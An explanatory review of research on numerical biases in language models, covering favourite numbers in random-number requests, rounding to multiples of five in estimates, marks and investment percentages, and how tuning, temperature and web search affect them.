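# Rounding and Other Built-in Biases in the Numbers Language Models Give, and Whether More Specific Prompts Remove Them

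## What is a numerical bias when many numbers would be acceptable?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write text by computing how probable each possible continuation is. People often ask these models for a number when several would be acceptable. "Give me a number between 1 and 30" has thirty correct answers. "How likely is this, from 0 to 100?" usually has several defensible ones, since the evidence for a forecast is seldom precise enough to distinguish 71 from 72. Models still favour some acceptable answers over others. They return numbers such as 17 and 42 far more often than chance would when asked for an arbitrary number, and their estimates are mostly multiples of five.

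Whether either habit is a bias depends on what the number is for. In a raffle, every ticket should have the same chance, but a forecast should match how often things happen, and a round number like 70 may do no harm there.

### How a model produces a number

Models read and write text in tokens, each of which can be a word, part of a word, or sometimes a single digit. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary at roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. At each step the model computes a score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A separate routine then draws one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Aboulalaâ compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, each as long as its token's probability, so the dart lands on long pieces more often but can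 also land on short ones. A high probability means that a token is typical of the text the model learned from, not that it is correct.

Temperature is a setting that changes the probabilities of the tokens before the software picks one. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they again add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1, they have about 0.69 and 0.31 at temperature 0.5, and about 0.55 and 0.45 at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) treats a change of temperature as, in effect, a change of model. This is sensible for numbers, because how often a model answers 17 depends on the temperature as well as on the model.

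A number can also take more than one token. In a model that writes digits one at a time, the reply 17 needs the token 1, then the token 7, then a token that ends the reply, and its probability is the product of the three tokens' probabilities. With invented figures of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.98, the product is about 0.53. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed such products for every whole number in a range. Ansari included the ending token because, without it, the probability of the reply 1 would include the probability of the reply 17. Some replies contain no bare number. In one small model that Ansari tested, the most likely first token was "Sure", at 0.407. Ansari therefore divided each number's probability by the total for all the valid numbers, which gives the distribution of answers among replies that consist of a valid number.

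Training on a very large body of text produces a base model, which only continues whatever text it receives. To get a random number from one, Ansari wrote two sample questions with answers, then a third question followed by "A:", and let the model complete the pattern. Instruction tuning is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant that follows requests. Nearly all chatbots people use are tuned models, but the base version is useful for comparison because a bias that appears only after tuning did not come from the original text alone.

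### The acceptable set and the built-in preference

The acceptable set of a prompt is all the numbers that would satisfy it. For "Give me a number between 1 and 30", the set is the whole numbers from 1 to 30, if we leave out fractions such as 12.5. A prompt is underspecified when its acceptable set has more than one member and the prompt gives no reason to choose one over another.

The set of acceptable answers is less clearly defined for the likelihood question. Any figure from 0 to 100 has the right form, but the evidence rules most of them out. If the evidence for rain tomorrow is fairly strong, 3 is a bad answer, while anything from 66 to 74 might be reasonable. Financial advice is similar. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, asked models to divide a client's money among 20 investment products. They acknowledge that no single division is correct and that reasonable advisers would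 disagree about the exact percentages, so 23 percent in bonds may be as defensible as 25.

A model has a built-in preference when it gives some acceptable numbers a higher probability than others, even though the prompt gives no reason to favour any of them. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, use "preference" in much the same way, for how a model divides its probability among valid answers in a given context. The term describes these probabilities and does not imply that the model wants anything.

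Huang and Liu add that equally valid answers need not be equally probable. Each answer is valid or invalid on its own, so if 17 satisfies a request, a model that replied 17 every time would never be wrong. Training on text rewards a model for matching how often each continuation occurs, so if people who need a number between 1 and 30 write 17 more often than 20, a well-fitted model will reproduce the imbalance.

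Ansari is stricter and argues that a model with no reason to prefer one answer should spread its probability evenly across all of them. Part of this disagreement comes from the prompts. Ansari's prompt asked for a *random* integer, whereas Huang and Liu's opening example asks only for a number. A model that always returns 17 isn't choosing randomly, so it doesn't do what Ansari's prompt asked. When the prompt doesn't say "random", the case for an even spread depends on how someone plans to use the answers.

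### Biased by which standard?

Thomas Kelly, in *Bias* (2022), defines a bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. A biased coin departs from the standard of a fair coin, and a biased judge departs from impartiality. Only the judge deserves criticism, so Kelly separates a pejorative sense of "bias" from an innocuous one. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing the innocuous sense. A review of *Bias* disputes the general definition, objecting that a referee who makes the same wrong call against both teams equally often is incompetent rather than biased. A language model's numbers are more like the coin than the judge, and despite these objections, Kelly's account is still useful for showing that anyone who calls a number biased must name the standard it departs from. Three such standards matter here.

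When a model is asked to choose at random among N acceptable numbers, each should have probability 1/N. This standard applies to a long run of answers or to the probabilities behind them, so a single answer of 17 is not evidence of bias.

An estimate is judged against the true value. Counting is the clearest example because only one answer is correct. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models strings of identical items and asked how many there were. Beyond a certain length, the models lost count, and the answers that missed by more than ten clustered on round numbers regardless of the true count. Forecasts are harder to check because a single event either happens or does not, so they have to be checked in batches. Of all the events that a model rates as 70 percent likely, about 70 percent should happen.

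In all other cases, a number can be judged by what the asker wanted but did not say. AI companies include this standard in their guidance for models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tells the model to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", and it lists "background desiderata", meaning preferences that users might not mention even when asked about their goals. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* likewise describes rules for handling underspecified instructions. With numbers, the unstated preference is often about precision. Someone who asks how likely rain is probably wants a round figure, since 68.4% would suggest more precision than the forecast supports. Someone who plans to rank two hundred job applicants by score wants fine distinctions, which scores clustered at 75 and 80 would not provide.

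*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models guess such wishes. The study drew up 60 plausible requirements for three writing tasks, left some out of each prompt, and checked whether the output met them anyway. In 41.1 percent of cases, the models satisfied an unstated requirement more than 98 percent of the time. But success on a given requirement varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when the prompt left it out. The tasks were explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products, so the results concern defaults in general and apply to numbers only by analogy.

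The same answer can pass one of these tests and fail another. A model that replies 70 whenever the evidence points anywhere from 68 to 72 fails the even-spread test, because it never gives the other four numbers. But the rounding adds little error. Rounding a whole number to the nearest multiple of five moves it by two points at most, and by 1.2 points on average if all final digits are equally common. That is precise enough for someone planning a picnic. A model that answers every likelihood question with a fair draw from 0 to 100 passes the even-spread test perfectly but is worthless as a forecaster. The model that always says 17 is fine for a teacher who needs a number for an exercise, but not for a raffle, where every number should be equally likely.

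### Total variation distance

To say how far a set of answers lies from an even spread, Ansari uses the total variation distance. For each number n in the set, take the gap between its probability P(n) and the even share 1/N, ignoring the sign. Add up the gaps and halve the total:

TV = ½ × Σ |P(n) − 1/N|

Suppose there are four options, with probabilities 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10. An even split would give each option 0.25. The gaps from 0.25 are 0.45, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, which add up to 0.90. This sum counts the excess twice, because any extra probability on one option is missing from the others, so we halve it to get 0.45. To make the split even, 45 percent of the probability would have to move from the first option to the others.

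An even spread scores 0. If one option has all the probability, the score reaches its maximum of 1 − 1/N, which is 0.75 for four options and about 0.97 for thirty. Because this maximum rises with N, a fair comparison between ranges of different sizes requires dividing each score by its maximum. The score does not show which options are favoured, or how many. Probabilities of 0.475, 0.475, 0.025 and 0.025 also give 0.45, although here the top two options are equally likely.

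Small samples also inflate the measured distance. If you draw 100 times from a fair source over the numbers 1 to 100, about 37 of the numbers will not come up, so the measured distance will be near 0.37 even though the true distance is 0. Ansari says earlier studies typically used about 100 calls per setting. In Ansari's own check, a cryptographic random number generator drew 200,000 times over a set range, and the measured distance was 0.0040.

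### The rounding index

Estimates need a different measure, because nobody expects forecasts to spread evenly from 0 to 100. Ross and Lo count how many of the answers are multiples of five and compare that share with chance:

b = (p − c)/(1 − c)

Here p is the observed share of multiples of five and c is the share that chance would produce. One in five whole numbers is a multiple of five, so c is 0.20. If 97 percent of a model's answers are multiples of five, the index is (0.97 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or about 0.96. An index of 0 means that multiples of five appear as often as chance would produce, and an index of 1 means that every answer is a multiple of five. A negative index, which can go as low as −0.25 when c is 0.20, means that the model avoids round numbers, as models often do when asked for a random number.

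The share of multiples of five expected by chance depends on the scale. On a scale from 0 to 100 inclusive, it is 21 in 101, close enough to 0.20 to ignore the difference. On a scale from 0 to 10, it is 3 in 11, or 0.27, so a baseline of 0.20 would suggest a slight rounding bias even in evenly distributed marks. In Ross and Lo's task, 0.20 is also only an approximate baseline, because the percentages in a portfolio must add up to 100. If all but one are multiples of five, the last must be too. The shares of multiples of five they found are high enough that the approximation changes little.

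Rounding bias means giving multiples of 5 or 10 more often than the task or the evidence warrants. The index measures only how often a model gives these multiples, not whether they are warranted. If the true values are round, as list prices and speed limits tend to be, an accurate model should have a high index.

### What temperature 0 hides

At temperature 0, a model returns its most probable option every time, even if that option is only slightly more likely than the others, so a hundred identical replies don't prove a strong preference. Suppose two models choose among the same four options. One gives the leading option a probability of 0.28 and the others 0.24 each, for a total variation distance from uniform of 0.03. The other gives it 0.97 and the rest 0.01 each, for a distance of 0.72. Calculating the distance from their replies at temperature 0 would give 0.75 for both.

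Huang and Liu found a real case in Qwen3-4B, a small model. For one wording of the 1-to-30 request, the model gave 17 a probability of 0.596 and 15 a probability of 0.404, so its temperature-0 answer was 17. When the researchers slightly changed a single internal value, the probabilities shifted to 0.492 and 0.507, and the answer became 15. Only about a tenth of the probability had moved, but the temperature-0 replies would show a complete change of favourite. They singled out this wording because it was the only one in which an edit they measured changed the favourite, and it began unusually close to a tie. Only two of their eighteen wordings gave both numbers a probability above 1 percent, so in most of the others a repeated answer did reflect a lopsided distribution, but temperature-0 replies alone are not enough to distinguish that from a near tie.

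Near-ties also make temperature-0 answers unstable. Ansari ran identical models on two machines that round their arithmetic differently, and the greedy answers matched in 117 of 125 conditions. In the other eight, tiny rounding differences changed which number was most probable.

Researchers can't control the temperature of 33 of Dai and Fan's 205 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family and Anthropic's releases from Opus 4.7 onward. A temperature of 0 also doesn't guarantee identical replies. When Dai and Fan repeated their counting test on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature 0, its results were no more consistent between runs than those of models without the control. Reading the probabilities directly is dependable, but it requires a model whose weights are public. For closed models, researchers have to sample many replies at a temperature above 0, or at whatever setting the provider has fixed,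 and accept the sampling error.

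## Which numbers do models choose when any number will do?

Psychologists asked people this question long before anyone could ask a language model. In 1976, Michael Kubovy and Joseph Psotka asked 558 passers-by for the first number between 0 and 9 that came to mind. They pooled the answers with those from three earlier studies and found that 28.4 percent of the 1,770 people had chosen 7, compared with the 10 percent expected from an even spread.

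Kubovy and Psotka thought that people look for a number that will seem spontaneous. The digits 0 and 1 are too obvious because they are endpoints, and so is 5, as the midpoint. The even numbers and the multiples of 3 follow a pattern, which leaves only 7. This list was a conjecture, but their follow-up experiments fit the general idea. The writer Ian Leslie reports that only about 17 percent of people chose 7 when the range was 6 to 15. The share was about the same when the experimenter asked for a number from 0 to 9 and casually added "like 7". If people simply liked 7, neither change should have mattered so much.

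Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2001), in *Randomness and Coincidences*, turned the explanation into a calculation. They assumed that people favour numbers that look like evidence of a random process, and they measured that evidence as

randomness(x) = log [P(x | random) / P(x | regular)]

The top half of the fraction is 1/10 for every digit. The bottom half measures how readily someone would produce the digit by picking a simple pattern and then a digit that fits it. The patterns are even numbers, multiples of 3, multiples of 5, powers of 2, each of the endpoints 0, 1 and 9 on its own, and a catch-all that contains every digit. The digit 6 is one of five even numbers, one of three multiples of 3 and one of ten digits in the catch-all. Its total is therefore 1/5 + 1/3 + 1/10, or about 0.63. The total for 7 is only 1/10, because 7 fits only the catch-all. A patterned process would produce 6 about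 six times as often as 7, so 7 is the better sign of randomness. The model ranked the ten digits in almost the same order as the 1,770 people did, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

People's favourite number varies by country, so arithmetic alone can't explain the preference. Gauvrit and Delahaye (2011), in *A short note on number preference*, cite studies in which participants in Nigeria chose 9 more often than 7 and participants in Turkey chose 3 most often. They suggest that culture may affect which properties of a number people notice.

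### Asking a model again and again

The obvious way to test a language model is to send it the same request many times and count how often each number appears. Renda, Hopkins and Carbin did this in an early study, *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?* (2023). They asked ChatGPT-4 for numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the 510 replies were far from even. In models whose probabilities they could read directly, instruction tuning made the spread less even, while larger model size and more examples in the prompt made it more even.

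West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested the effect of tuning more closely. They asked the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and four tuned versions of it for a random integer from 0 to 10, and collected 1,500 valid answers from each. By a chi-squared measure, the tuned versions' answers were roughly ten times or more as far from an even spread as the base model's. Meta's own tuned version answered 7 most of the time. But 7 was also the base model's most common answer, by a much smaller margin, so tuning seems to have exaggerated a preference that already existed. The versions with 70 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training) spread their answers less evenly than those with 8 billion.

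The widest survey of this kind, *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025), asked six models to pick a number, using seven languages, three ranges and six temperatures. It made 100 calls per combination, or 75,600 in total. For the range 1 to 5, the models mostly answered 3 or 4. For 1 to 10, they mostly answered 5 or 7, and three of them (GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0) gave 7 in about 80 percent of their replies. For 1 to 100, the popular answers were 37, 47 and 73.

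The answers varied with language. At temperature 2, Gemini 2.0 answered 7 every time in English but only 34 percent of the time in Japanese, and Llama 3.1 favoured 8 in Chinese and Russian. One of the six models, DeepSeek-R1, writes out its reasoning before it answers, sometimes for minutes. The reasoning included suggestions to roll dice, read digits of pi or run a line of Python, which the model had no means of doing. Sometimes the model settled on one number in its reasoning and then gave another. Its answers were still about as predictable as those of the other models.

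Counting replies works well for finding a model's favourite numbers but poorly for finding the ones it avoids. Even a fair source misses about 37 of the numbers from 1 to 100 in 100 draws, so if 30 doesn't appear in 100 replies, that is almost no evidence that the model avoids it.

### Computing the probabilities instead

Ansari avoided this problem by computing the probabilities directly. The study covers 18 families of models with public weights and five ranges, from 1 to 5 up to 1 to 100. For each number n, the calculation is

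P(n) = Σ P(spelling) × P(stop | spelling)

The sum runs over two spellings because most models have separate tokens for "17" with and without a space in front, and their probabilities can differ greatly. The last term is the probability of the ending token.

For example, suppose a model writes one digit at a time and nearly always answers 14 or 17. It might start its reply with the digit 1 in 95 percent of cases, but stop there in only one in ten thousand of those cases. The probability of the answer 1 is then 0.000095, but leaving out the stopping term would put it at 0.95 and make 1 look like the model's most common answer.

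Ansari calls the sum of these probabilities over the whole range the valid mass. It is the chance that the model replies with only a number in the range. When the valid mass is low, the spread of numbers describes only a small part of what the model does. For example, the base version of Mistral-7B had a total variation distance of 0.061 for the range 1 to 30, which would have made it the most even model in the study. But its valid mass was 0.027, so that distance described fewer than 3 percent of its replies. Ansari excluded every case with a valid mass below 0.10.

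As a check, Ansari drew 5,000 replies from one small model, Qwen3-0.6B. Its most common number had a calculated probability of 0.579 and a frequency of 0.587 in the sample. The agreement is reassuring, but it covers only one model and one setting.

To compare base and tuned models fairly, Ansari needed prompts that led both to give a number next. The two sample questions and answers were enough for the base models. For the tuned models, Ansari used an ordinary chat request and started the reply with "Answer:".

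### More concentrated, but not on the same number

In all fifteen pairs of base and tuned models that gave usable answers, the tuned model's choices were less evenly spread than the base model's. The table shows eight of the pairs for the range 1 to 30, where the largest possible distance from an even spread is 0.967.

| Model | Distance, base | Distance, tuned | Favourite, base | Favourite, tuned |
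|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| gemma-3-1b | 0.178 | 0.964 | 30 | 15 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.196 | 0.946 | 15 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.235 | 0.910 | 17 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

The tuned gemma-3-4b gives 17 a probability of 0.9996, while its base version gives 17 slightly less than it would get if all the numbers were equally likely. SmolLM2-1.7B changed least with tuning, and its tuned version still spreads probability more evenly than several base models in the study.

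*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. When asked for a digit from 0 to 9, the base version chose no digit with more than 14 percent probability, while the tuned version chose 3 with 69 percent probability.

Tuning did not consistently raise the probability of 17 in Ansari's results. The probability rose in ten pairs and fell in five. In Qwen3-1.7B it fell from 0.178, the highest of any number, to 0.0004, while the probability of 15 rose to 0.993. For this range, a base model's most likely number is little help in predicting the tuned model's.

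Models agree much more on small ranges than on larger ones. Ansari tested most tuned models twice, once with the reply already started and once without, which gave 33 sets of results for each range. In 30 of the 33 sets for 1 to 5, the favourite was 3, and in 28 of the 33 sets for 1 to 10, it was 7. Most base models had the same two favourites, so the tuned models' preference was already visible before tuning. For the ranges that went above 10, the most common favourites were 14 for 1 to 20, 17 for 1 to 30 and 42 for 1 to 100, but none was the favourite in more than 14 of the 33 sets.

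These larger numbers don't match human choices very well either, although the human evidence is informal. Discover's *The Power of...7 ?* polled readers on the range 1 to 20 and found that 17 and 7 were the most popular. Each of those led in only two of Ansari's 33 sets of results. For 1 to 100, Nelson's *The Consistency of Random Numbers* (2013) found that 5, 67 and 69 tied for first place among people. The number 42 did stand out in Nelson's data, but among people who had named their *favourite* number.

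### Round numbers and endpoints

Tuned models give different numbers, but they largely avoid the same ones. The next table shows how much probability the typical model gave to three groups of numbers, as a multiple of each group's fair share. A value of 1 means no preference. The endpoints are the number 1 and the top of the range, and Ansari excluded them from the other two groups.

| Group | Model | 1 to 20 | 1 to 30 | 1 to 100 |
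|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoints | base | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| | tuned | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multiples of 10 | base | 0.99 | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| | tuned | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Other multiples of 5 | base | 1.31 | 1.33 | 1.10 |
| | tuned | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

Base models return the endpoints less than half as often as they should, and tuned models almost never return them. Only tuned models avoid round numbers, and they avoid multiples of 10 more strongly than other multiples of 5. Base models give multiples of 10 about as often as they should, and other multiples of 5 slightly more often than they should.

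The figures for 1 to 100 are the most reliable because that range has nine multiples of 10 once the endpoints are removed. The typical tuned model gives all nine together less than half a percent of their fair share. The range 1 to 30 has only 10 and 20, so its drop from 1.12 to 0.06 depends on two numbers.

We can use the rounding index to compare this with the rounding of estimates. If we combine Ansari's typical figures for 1 to 100, multiples of five make up about 20 percent of a base model's answers and less than 2 percent of a tuned model's. This gives an index of about 0 for the base model and −0.23 for the tuned one, close to the minimum of −0.25. Language models therefore don't favor round numbers in every task. Tuned models round heavily when asked for an estimate but avoid round numbers almost completely when asked for a random number.

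There is some evidence that people avoid round numbers too. Kubovy and Psotka's account covers endpoints but not round numbers, and Ansari treats round-number avoidance as a habit with no counterpart in the human studies the paper cites. But Coronado-Blázquez mentions a YouTube channel's survey of 200,000 people, in which multiples of 10 were the least popular choices between 1 and 100. A self-selected online audience isn't a careful sample, but the result suggests that models could have picked up the habit from people. Ansari suggests that tuning data may pass on people's habits in choosing numbers, but did not test the idea.

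### Why the preference for odd numbers needs care

Kubovy and Psotka's explanation also implies that people avoid even numbers. Results for the range 1 to 5 don't show whether tuned models do so in general. Excluding the endpoints, the models gave odd numbers 4.40 times their fair share, but the only odd number left is 3, which nearly every tuned model gives most often.

In larger ranges, a model that avoids multiples of 10 will give more odd numbers without any separate bias towards them, because all multiples of 10 are even. Ansari therefore removed all multiples of 5, both endpoints and each model's most frequent answer, then compared the average frequency of the remaining odd numbers with that of the remaining even ones.

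After these corrections, the typical tuned model still gave odd numbers more probability, by a factor of 1.64 for the range 1 to 20, 1.24 for 1 to 30 and 2.09 for 1 to 100. But in the two smaller ranges, a third of the results went the other way, a split that could easily happen by chance. A large majority favoured odd numbers only for 1 to 100 (27 of 33), and the factor there dropped to 1.20 when Ansari removed each model's top three numbers instead of just the top one. Base models slightly favoured odd numbers in the same range, by a factor of 1.16.

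The apparent preference for odd numbers might partly be a preference for primes or a dislike of multiples of 3. Ansari couldn't separate these two explanations because, with multiples of 5 and the endpoint 1 removed, the only odd numbers up to 30 that aren't prime are 9, 21 and 27, all multiples of 3.

Models don't generally avoid the midpoint of a range, which is supposedly why people avoid 5. In the range 1 to 5, models choose the midpoint, 3, most often. In larger ranges the midpoint is often a round number, so Ansari looked at the nearest number above it that isn't a multiple of 5, such as 16 for 1 to 30. Models gave these numbers fairly ordinary probabilities. Only tuned models in the range 1 to 100 ranked the number below the middle of the comparison group, and the difference was slight.

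### Is the sampling software to blame?

The software that draws tokens often discards the unlikely ones first. A common method, top-p sampling, keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a set level, such as 95 percent, and drops the rest. This could make a model's mildly uneven choice of numbers look very uneven, and counting its replies would not reveal the cause.

The models in Ansari's study concentrate on certain numbers even at temperature 1 with nothing discarded, so the sampling settings can't be the cause. Applying top-p at 95 percent to the same probabilities typically added 0.035 to the distance from an even spread, and never more than 0.082. The smallest change between a base model and its tuned version was larger, at 0.115.

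The software can matter more at lower temperatures. At a temperature of 0.7, top-p sampling on one machine raised the probability of Qwen3-0.6B's most likely number from 0.579 to 0.799 and reduced how many different numbers the model could return from 30 to 5. On a second machine, the model could still return 11. This was the largest such effect Ansari found.

### Larger models, reasoning and other prompts

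Ansari tested only models with public weights and at most 8 billion parameters, and the results rest mainly on one English prompt. The base models also saw two sample answers, while the tuned models saw none. Renda and colleagues had found that examples spread a model's answers more evenly, so the samples may account for some of the gap between base and tuned models. They are unlikely to account for all of it, since West and Potts gave no examples to either kind of model and also found a large gap.

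The evidence for closed models comes from counting their replies. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven large models, most of them closed, for a random integer from −10 to 10. They repeated the request 50 times at temperature 1, in English and in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same number every time in both languages. Kimi K2.5 varied its answers in English but not in Chinese. Most of the models favoured 3 and 7 (or −3 and −7), which are neither round numbers nor endpoints of the range.

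Endpoint avoidance has exceptions. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that one family of models had 1 as its favourite number from 1 to 100. The favourites of four other families were 73, 47, 53 and 42, and the paper's main model answered 42 in 78 percent of requests. Coronado-Blázquez found that Gemini 2.0 also favoured 1 when asked in Japanese for a number from 1 to 5.

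Ansari also switched off the reasoning that the Qwen3 models normally write out before they answer, so that the number would come first. Gu and colleagues tested Qwen3 with reasoning on and found that its answers still clustered on numbers such as 7 and 42, but when they turned reasoning off, it answered 42 every time for the range 1 to 100. Ansari's figures may therefore overstate how concentrated Qwen3's answers are in its default mode, though those answers are still far from evenly spread.

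## How strongly do models round estimates, marks and percentages?

Models mostly give multiples of five when a number should be informative, such as a share of someone's savings or a mark for an essay. The clearest measurements come from Ross and Lo's study of investment advice, which covers rounding only in an appendix.

### Dividing a client's money

Ross and Lo tested whether models take a client's whole situation into account. They invented 1,000 clients with different ages, incomes, savings, debts, families and attitudes to risk. They combined these traits using Latin hypercube sampling, which covers the full range of each trait while keeping the traits nearly unrelated. Older clients were about as likely to be rich as young ones, so the researchers could work out which trait had changed the advice.

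Each prompt told the model that it was an experienced financial adviser, described one client and listed 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency. The model had to choose products, give each a percentage, with the percentages adding up to 100, and explain its choices. The prompt didn't ask for round numbers. Ross and Lo tested four OpenAI models: GPT-4o and the Nano, Mini and full-size versions of the newer GPT-5.4.

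Nearly all of GPT-4o's percentages were multiples of five, as were 89 to 97 percent of those from the three GPT-5.4 models. The four models' rounding indices therefore range from 0.87 to 1.00, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

It's hard to say how much of this rounding is excessive, because the study didn't compare the models with human advisers, who may well round too. The effect on any one client is small. Giving bonds 25 percent instead of 23 moves $2,000 in a $100,000 portfolio. GPT-4o's advice was also too crude to need finer numbers. When Ross and Lo fitted statistical models to its answers, the client's stated risk tolerance, which had only four levels, carried 88 percent of the weight in predicting the share that went into stocks. But crude advice can't fully explain the rounding, because the full-size GPT-5.4 still rounded at least 89 percent of the time, even though risk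 tolerance carried only 55 percent of the weight and other traits mattered more than they did for GPT-4o.

### What changed when the models searched the web

In a second condition, the prompt required the model to look up interest rates, recent market performance and economic conditions before giving advice. The share of multiples of five fell to between 63 and 69 percent for the GPT-5.4 models, and their indices fell to between 0.54 and 0.61. GPT-4o's share fell only from 100 to 96 percent. The prompt had to require the search, because the model never ran one when search was merely available and ran searches for only 0.7 percent of clients when the prompt encouraged it.

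Search may have given the models reasons to choose finer percentages. Or it may have made precise figures more likely in their replies just by showing them precise figures, such as an interest rate of 4.3 percent. Ross and Lo didn't test which of these happened, but some of their other results are relevant.

The researchers had two models from other companies compare the written explanations with and without search, for 100 clients per adviser model. For the full-size GPT-5.4, these judges always found that the explanation written with search made better use of current market conditions. For GPT-4o, they found this only 10 percent of the time and otherwise saw no difference. So GPT-4o made little use of what it found, and it also kept rounding. But models that used their search results more didn't always round less. GPT-5.4 Nano's explanation with search was judged better only 45 percent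 of the time, yet its rounding fell about as much as that of the larger GPT-5.4 models. The pattern would fit whether models learn from their search results or copy their style, since a model that ignores the results does neither.

The other results make it less likely that search gave the models better reasons for each client's percentages. The required searches were about the market, so they would return much the same facts for every client, and the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios became more alike across clients with search. Spreading the money more widely might create small, uneven shares, but it can't explain the change. GPT-4o's portfolios gained the most diversification from search and the full-size GPT-5.4's gained the least, which is the opposite of what that explanation would predict.

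The drop in rounding also looks larger than it is. The percentages must total 100, so one unrounded percentage always requires at least one other, and up to half of them may be there only to make the total correct. A simple experiment could separate the two explanations by giving the models the same search results with every figure rounded and checking whether the rounding in the portfolios returns.

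### Marks out of 100

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara had found the same pattern in marking two years earlier. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate summaries of news articles from 1 to 100. Across 64,000 ratings, scores peaked at 60, 70, 80 and 90, and also at 75, 85 and 95. The models gave 90 and 95 far more often than 92, and rarely gave anything below 60.

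That December, Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues (2024), in *CBEVAL*, described round-number bias as unexplored in language models, though Stureborg and colleagues had described it in May. They asked for marks from 1 to 100 on 1,000 student essays, and the marks fell mostly on multiples of five. The most common was 65, which they say came first across all the datasets and measures they tried. They don't compare these marks with a teacher's, so the result doesn't show how far the marks are from the right ones. Both studies found rounding, but the most common marks differed, since the news summaries in the earlier study drew 90s and 95s.

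Shaikh and colleagues also found that models treat round numbers differently when they read them. They asked GPT-4o-mini to choose between two stocks, A and B, and told it how often stock A made a loss, trying every percentage from 0 to 100. The probability of choosing A should fall steadily as losses become more frequent, but it jumped at multiples of 10. The model could therefore be more likely to choose A when it lost money 30 percent of the time than when it lost money 29 percent of the time.

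Rounding undercuts the usual reason for marking out of 100, which is to separate candidates who would tie on a shorter scale. Stureborg and colleagues measured how well GPT-4's ratings matched the rankings of human experts, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical. Averaged over four aspects of quality, the correlation rose from 0.34 on a scale of 1 to 5 to 0.43 on a scale of 1 to 10, then fell to 0.38 on a scale of 1 to 100. Rounding may be one reason the 100-point scale did worse than the 10-point one, though the experiment wasn't designed to isolate its effect. On coherence, one of the four aspects, the 100-point scale did best.

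### How many different percentages do models use?

Newer models also use few distinct numbers. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They gave each model a probability between 0 and 100 and asked for a word or short phrase to describe it, such as "likely". Then, in a separate request, they asked what number that phrase stood for. Each model did this 150 times, starting from 26 different numbers, and replied with only 8 to 23 different numbers, depending on the model.

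Some of this coarseness comes from the words, because a model that calls everything from 60 to 80 "likely" has lost the differences within that range before it gives a number. The count also doesn't show whether the numbers were multiples of five. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) provides more direct evidence on this from models rating their own answers on a scale of 0 to 100. It reports that multiples of five accounted for over 92 percent of the probability on the five most likely tokens in both models it examined.

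Petridis and colleagues also calculated the minimum error that comes from using only a few numbers. If a model uses k evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 100, each covers a range 100/k wide, so the true value is at most 50/k away from it and 25/k away on average. GPT-5.5 used 15 numbers, so its unavoidable error averages about 1.7 points. Its actual average error was 4.5 points, so most of the error had other causes, including any uneven spacing of the numbers.

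Using more numbers didn't make the models more consistent either. GPT-5.4 used only 9 different numbers and had an average error of 5.0 points, while GPT-OSS-20B used 23, the most of any model, and had an average error of 8.3. Rounding is therefore a fairly minor problem when models translate words into percentages.

### Short scales and favourite scores

Models' scores cluster even on a scale of 0 to 9, which leaves little room for rounding to fives. In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four instruction-tuned models rate translations in seven language pairs. The human scores were distributed differently in each pair, yet the models' scores often clustered around 8. The more sharply peaked a model's scores were, the less they tended to agree with the human ones (a correlation of −0.60). This doesn't prove that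 the clustering caused the disagreement, because a model that can't tell a good translation from a bad one might also give most of them an 8.

If a judge model favours certain scores, it might be possible to measure that preference separately and subtract it. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) tried to measure it in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* by asking the judge for random numbers. Their scales were 0 to 4, 1 to 5 and 0 to 5, so the method addresses favourite scores in general, not rounding to fives.

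They began by having ChatGPT write 100 versions of a request for a random integer on the scale, and kept the ten that a language model would find most natural. They gave these to the judge, read off the probability of each score, and averaged over the ten requests. A judge with no preference would give every score an equal share. If a score gets more than that, the method lowers its probability in real marking, and if it gets less, the method raises it:

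corrected P(y) ∝ P(y) × [U(y) / R(y)]^λ

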